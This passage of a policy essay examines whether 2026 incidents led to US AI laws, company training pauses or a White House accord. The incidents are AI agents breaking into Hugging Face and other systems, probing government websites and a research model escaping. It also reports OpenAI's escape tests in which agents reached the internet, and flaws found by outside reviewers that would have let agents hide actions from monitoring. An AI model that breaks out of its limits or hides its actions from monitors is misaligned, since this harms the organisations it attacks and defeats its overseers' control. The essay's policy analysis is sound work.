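This supports the view in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than creating international frameworks. Some American states already have relevant laws. California's law, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours after a developer determines that an incident occurred. Both laws focus on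 death, injury or a heightened risk of catastrophe, so they may not cover a break-in that hurt nobody. Neither law shortens the time a developer takes to notice an incident.

### Which responses the incidents caused

Some of the most important measures that came after July could not have been responses to the Hugging Face attack, given their dates.

| Date | Measure | Legally binding? | Did the Hugging Face attack cause it? |
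|---|---|---|---|
| 6 July | Illinois's AI audit law signed | Yes | No, the law came first |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces its first pause | No | Probably in part |
| 31 August | Anthropic describes its pauses | No | Its own incidents are a likelier cause |
| Early September | Hawley investigates OpenAI | Sets no rule | Yes, the attack is its subject |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for a slower pace | No | Possibly in part |
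| 20 September | OpenAI begins its second pause | No | A later incident did |
| 25 September | US–China dialogue announced | No | Possibly |
| 29 September | White House accord signed | No | Possibly |
| 30 September | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirms an inquiry into AI companies | Sets no rule, but the FTC can demand evidence | Probably not |
| 1 January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act takes effect | Yes | No, the state finalised it by April 2026 |

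Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that the FTC inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. The attack can therefore hardly explain why officials started the inquiry, though it may have influenced it later, for instance by adding to the questions they asked.

Both binding laws in the table came from political efforts that were under way before the attack. On 27 July, two weeks after the attack, another binding change came into force that postponed the European Union's rules for high-risk AI, according to The National Law Review. Legislators had prepared the postponement long before the attack, so it doesn't mean that the EU ignored the attack.

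The order of events is weak evidence even for measures that came later. Suppose that governments took one notable step on AI every 30 days on average, at random times, and that incidents had no effect on them. There were 80 days between the start of the Hugging Face attack and the White House accord. The chance of at least one notable step in that period would be

$$1-e^{-80/30}$$

or about 93 per cent. An observer who expected the attack to produce a response would almost certainly find something that looked like one.

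There is better evidence about what caused the companies' pauses, because the companies gave reasons for them. OpenAI linked its second pause to the escape of a research model. Its first pause has two plausible causes. OpenAI was still dealing with the Hugging Face attack, but on 7 August it had also announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's highest level of cyber risk. It might have tightened its controls for that reason alone. The two causes are hard to separate, because the attack was also evidence of what such models could do.

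Amodei's essay has another plausible cause. He wrote that AI systems across the industry had begun to help improve their successors, which would worry him even if no agent had broken into anything. He had also published long warnings about AI in January. The incidents may have made other executives more willing to agree with him.

The timing of the accord suggests but doesn't prove that the incidents led to it. By 14 September Trump had rejected guardrails, and 15 days later he signed a document about safety. Between those dates, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed American government websites, and it stopped training its best models. These events may have persuaded him to do something. He may equally have seen an unenforceable promise as an easy way to answer public concern without changing his position. The companies could also have hoped that signing would make binding rules less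 likely, a motive they would share with the scientists at Asilomar.

None of the government measures that the attack might have caused is a binding limit. Legislation usually takes much longer than 80 days, so this doesn't show that the incidents failed to produce control. The treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere came nine years after Castle Bravo, and the Montreal Protocol came 28 months after scientists reported the loss of ozone over Antarctica.

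### Whether the pressure will last

A Foreign Affairs article of September 2026 argues that incidents like these are unlikely to produce lasting oversight on their own. Governments need public support to create and maintain oversight, but the scale of the threat from AI is still abstract. According to the article, the incidents alarmed Washington, but they were remote from most people's daily lives and had not caused large-scale damage. AI has had no equivalent of the atomic bombings of 1945, which turned fear into political action, but the article insists that the world cannot wait for one. Minval published the article in Russian translation, and Digi24's *Norocul se poate epuiza* summarised it in Romanian.

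Fallout worried the public more than the AI incidents have, plausibly because it was in their children's milk. Most people have never used Hugging Face, and an AI agent breaking into it does not obviously threaten their children.

The Medicare incident is harder to describe as remote, because almost every Australian relies on the scheme and most would understand at once why a stranger should not have access to its systems. If lasting pressure depends on closeness to daily life, the incident should create more of it in Australia than the Hugging Face attack does in the United States. Such a difference would be good evidence for the article's explanation, though the pressure would also depend on how much harm each country thought it had suffered.

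The article's own history also raises a doubt about how much public pressure is necessary, because frightened voters were apparently not the main reason for restraint in several countries that gave up nuclear weapons programmes. According to the article, South Korea and Taiwan abandoned early programmes because the United States pressed them hard, offering protection and access to its markets and threatening to withdraw military support. Sweden and Switzerland gave up theirs largely because of the cost, and Argentina and Brazil did so after becoming democracies and seeking better relations with their neighbours.

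A government could put similar pressure on AI companies by refusing to buy from them or by making their access to advanced chips conditional on safety measures, but it would have to want a limit. The United States wanted Taiwan to stop, whereas Trump has said that he doesn't want to put the brakes on AI. So the article may be right that the incidents will not lead to lasting federal oversight, but partly because the government is also reluctant, which makes the public's lack of interest matter more.

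The Cuban missile crisis shows that a near miss can sometimes be enough to make governments act. It did far less physical damage than people feared, yet the United States and the Soviet Union set up the hotline within a year. The Foreign Affairs article describes how a Soviet submarine nearly used a nuclear torpedo and how American officials planned an invasion without knowing how many Soviet nuclear weapons were in Cuba. Kennedy and Khrushchev had good reason to feel personally threatened. But the public was frightened too, so the crisis does not show what leaders would do after a near miss that most people barely noticed.

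Organisations that AI agents have harmed could also add pressure. OpenAI has told more than 100 of them about unauthorised activity. Unlike the ten million victims who each lose $10 in the earlier example, an organisation with a large repair bill has a reason to sue and can afford a lawyer. It may also ask its insurer or its government for help. This pressure would matter less if most incidents were trivial, or if the victims preferred to keep quiet about their weak security.

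Companies acted within weeks, without waiting for the public, which is the strongest argument against the article. OpenAI announced its first pause 29 days after it traced the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic described its measures 32 days after disclosing its break-ins. Both responses came far sooner than the treaties on nuclear testing and ozone. This supports the idea that a few decision-makers can respond quickly, at least when they run the systems that caused the harm and can stop them without anyone else's consent.

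But the circumstances were unusually favourable because the agents were running inside the companies' own tests and training, where their developers could trace them and switch them off. Nobody could do the same if the agents ran on copies of an open-weight model in many places. Monitoring data centres would probably not have prevented these incidents, because the developers were using their chips for permitted work.

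### What was left by late October

If the pressure from an incident fades, measures that cost a company money every day should disappear first. This is roughly what happened at OpenAI, where the second pause ended on 1 October but the company kept new restrictions on internet access and improved its systems for monitoring agents and shutting them down. These measures may reduce the risk of another break-in without slowing development much.

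OpenAI tested the new defences by having teams of agents try to escape. According to Asianet Newsable, some succeeded, moving between systems and reaching the internet, and the company then repaired the weaknesses they had found. OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitoring. The word "trivially" leaves open whether a more capable or persistent agent could do so.

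The tests also helped people outside the company by revealing a security flaw in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. Its developers had fixed the underlying error in February without realising that it was a security problem, but had not released a new version, so users remained exposed for months. The developers have since released the fix, but each user still has to install it.

Outside checks of OpenAI's defences have been less reassuring. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI safety, announced on 22 October that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have allowed agents to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The weaknesses were found in a pilot review earlier in the year, so they do not show that the September overhaul failed, but they do suggest that outside evaluators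 of the kind Amodei proposed can be useful. OpenAI told the two organisations it had repaired every weakness that affected the safeguards it was using, but they had not verified the repairs.
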